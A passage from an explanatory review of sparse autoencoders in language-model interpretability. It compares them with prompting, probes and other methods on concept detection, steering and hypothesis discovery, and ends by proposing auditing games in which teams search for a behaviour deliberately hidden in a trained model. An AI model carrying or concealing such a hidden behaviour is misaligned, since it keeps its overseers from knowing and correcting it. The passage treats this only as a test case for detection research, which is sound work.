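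| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Ask a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tune a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, by description | Use the latent that the concept came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
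| SAE, by examples | Use the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Count words in the text | 0.914 | – |

The lowest score above 0 is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 17% of the SAE-steered answers scored any points. For prompting, the share was at least 45%. The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions, but difference in means, a simple subtraction, also beat SAEs.

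The detection scores suggest that bad descriptions were a large part of the problem. When the researchers used examples to choose the latent, the same SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to be shallow and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. However, counting words scored 0.914 without any access to the model, so the test probably can't measure how well a method detects anything more abstract than vocabulary.

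Poor descriptions can't fully explain why SAE latents steered badly, because latents chosen by example steered no better. Most of the other methods that add a fixed direction to the activations also did badly. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. The SAE's poor results therefore partly reflect a weakness of this kind of steering, though ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for steering, did much better.

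### Choosing better latents to steer with

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this share predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents gave scores close to AxBench's LoRA result on several forums. Randomly chosen latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench.

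This is good evidence that some latents steer well and that AxBench's average obscures this, but it doesn't overturn AxBench's ranking. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested how well each method could produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which the SAE had a good latent. The LoRA score also comes from AxBench, which used different concepts, so LoRA might have done better on simple labels such as "baseball" too. Prompting did do better on these labels, and it still outperformed the SAEs.

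Jørgensen and Hansen seem to be mistaken in describing AxBench as using one steering strength for all latents, since Wu and colleagues report tuning it for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each latent, so their improvement probably came from the selection of latents and labels.

*From Input to Output* (2026) keeps AxBench's concepts but discards latents that seem unlikely to steer well. An agent describes what activates each latent and how the latent affects the output, and a judge uses this description to decide whether to keep it. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the steering score, averaged over different shares of latents kept, was 23.2% higher than when all latents were kept. This is a rise from 0.140 to about 0.17, while prompting scored 0.731 at the same layer in AxBench. The gain over an earlier filter based only on a latent's effect on the output was 30.5%.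 If both percentages refer to the same measure, the earlier filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is why SAEs lost. When someone can name a concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe, or put it in a prompt. Neither is possible if the task is to find out which concepts matter. For example, a researcher with thousands of news headlines and their click counts may want to know what attracts readers. An SAE supplies a list of candidates long enough to include concepts the researcher didn't expect, but still short enough to search.

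The best evidence that Peng and colleagues cite is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva and co-workers published in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome, such as clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks.

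The researchers compared the SAE's hypotheses with those from language model prompts, topic models, short word sequences and the embeddings without an SAE. The SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and raters found them more helpful. Many positive reports on SAEs lack such a comparison. But several of the people who developed the method also wrote *Position*, so that paper's argument and its main evidence aren't independent. The SAEs were also trained on embeddings of whole texts, so the result is weak evidence about SAEs trained on a language model's internal activations, the kind SAEBench evaluates.

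Imperfect latents also do less harm in discovery than in detection. If a latent for protests misses a fifth of the relevant headlines, a detector based on it misses them too. A researcher looking for hypotheses needs the latent only to suggest the idea, and can then label the headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis on those labels, without the SAE. This check is essential because searching many latents produces false leads. If none of 65,000 latents were related to clicks, about 3,250 would still pass a test at the 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAE-generated concepts with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses another source of false leads by changing the second step to select latents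 that predict the outcome after accounting for variables the researcher names.

Researchers have used a similar approach to compare language models by their answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok-4 asks users for more context more often than GPT-5 does (a difference of 45.6, apparently in percentage points), and that GPT-OSS-120B uses tables more than a Qwen3 model does (a difference of 38.1). Anyone can check these differences by reading the answers, but that doesn't show whether a language model asked to compare the same answers would also have found them.

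Simpler methods may also be able to discover things, which is the weak point in the argument for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find faults in two of their datasets. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, and the latent was often right. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation separated the two because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers also found both faults with logistic regression, by looking at the examples on which it was most active or its predictions conflicted with the labels.

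However, they found both faults with the SAE first, and a fault is easier to find with a second method once one knows it is there. Similarly, Smith and colleagues noticed from a question-mark latent that only their harmless examples contained questions, and they doubt that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Removing such accidental cues also helped their linear probe, so an SAE had already contributed to the comparison that the SAEs lost. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that an ordinary probe yields one direction per task, whereas an SAE can show several separate reasons why two sets of text differ.

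Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers will consider steering and other uses of known concepts more important. They don't claim that SAEs must fail at those uses, and they cite some positive results. This makes their distinction between discovering concepts and using known ones helpful for choosing applications but hard to refute. They drew it after seeing which results were positive, so it should be tested by checking whether SAEs keep beating simpler methods in new studies of discovery.

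### Why labelled benchmarks miss discovery

SAEBench's labelled tests can't show whether an SAE has found concepts that nobody thought to label, because they score only the latents that best match concepts chosen in advance. An SAE with 10,000 extra good latents for unlabelled concepts would get the same sparse probing score as one without them. Adding more labels would broaden the tests, but they would still cover only concepts that someone had already thought of.

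Autointerp needs no labels, but it scores each latent separately. An SAE with a thousand readable latents for punctuation could therefore score as well as one whose latents cover a thousand different subjects.

A test of discovery needs some other way to recognise a good answer. In hypothesis generation, researchers check answers against an outcome such as clicks, measured on texts that weren't used in the search. They could rank SAEs in the same way by changing only the SAE and keeping the data, the selection method and the describer fixed. In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is, some with SAEs and some without. The game can measure discovery directly because the organisers know the answer. Smith and colleagues mention both auditing and hypothesis generation as potentially useful applications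 of SAEs. For a fair comparison, the teams without SAEs would need equally good tools and as much time, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that the advantage of SAEs often disappeared once they improved the baselines.
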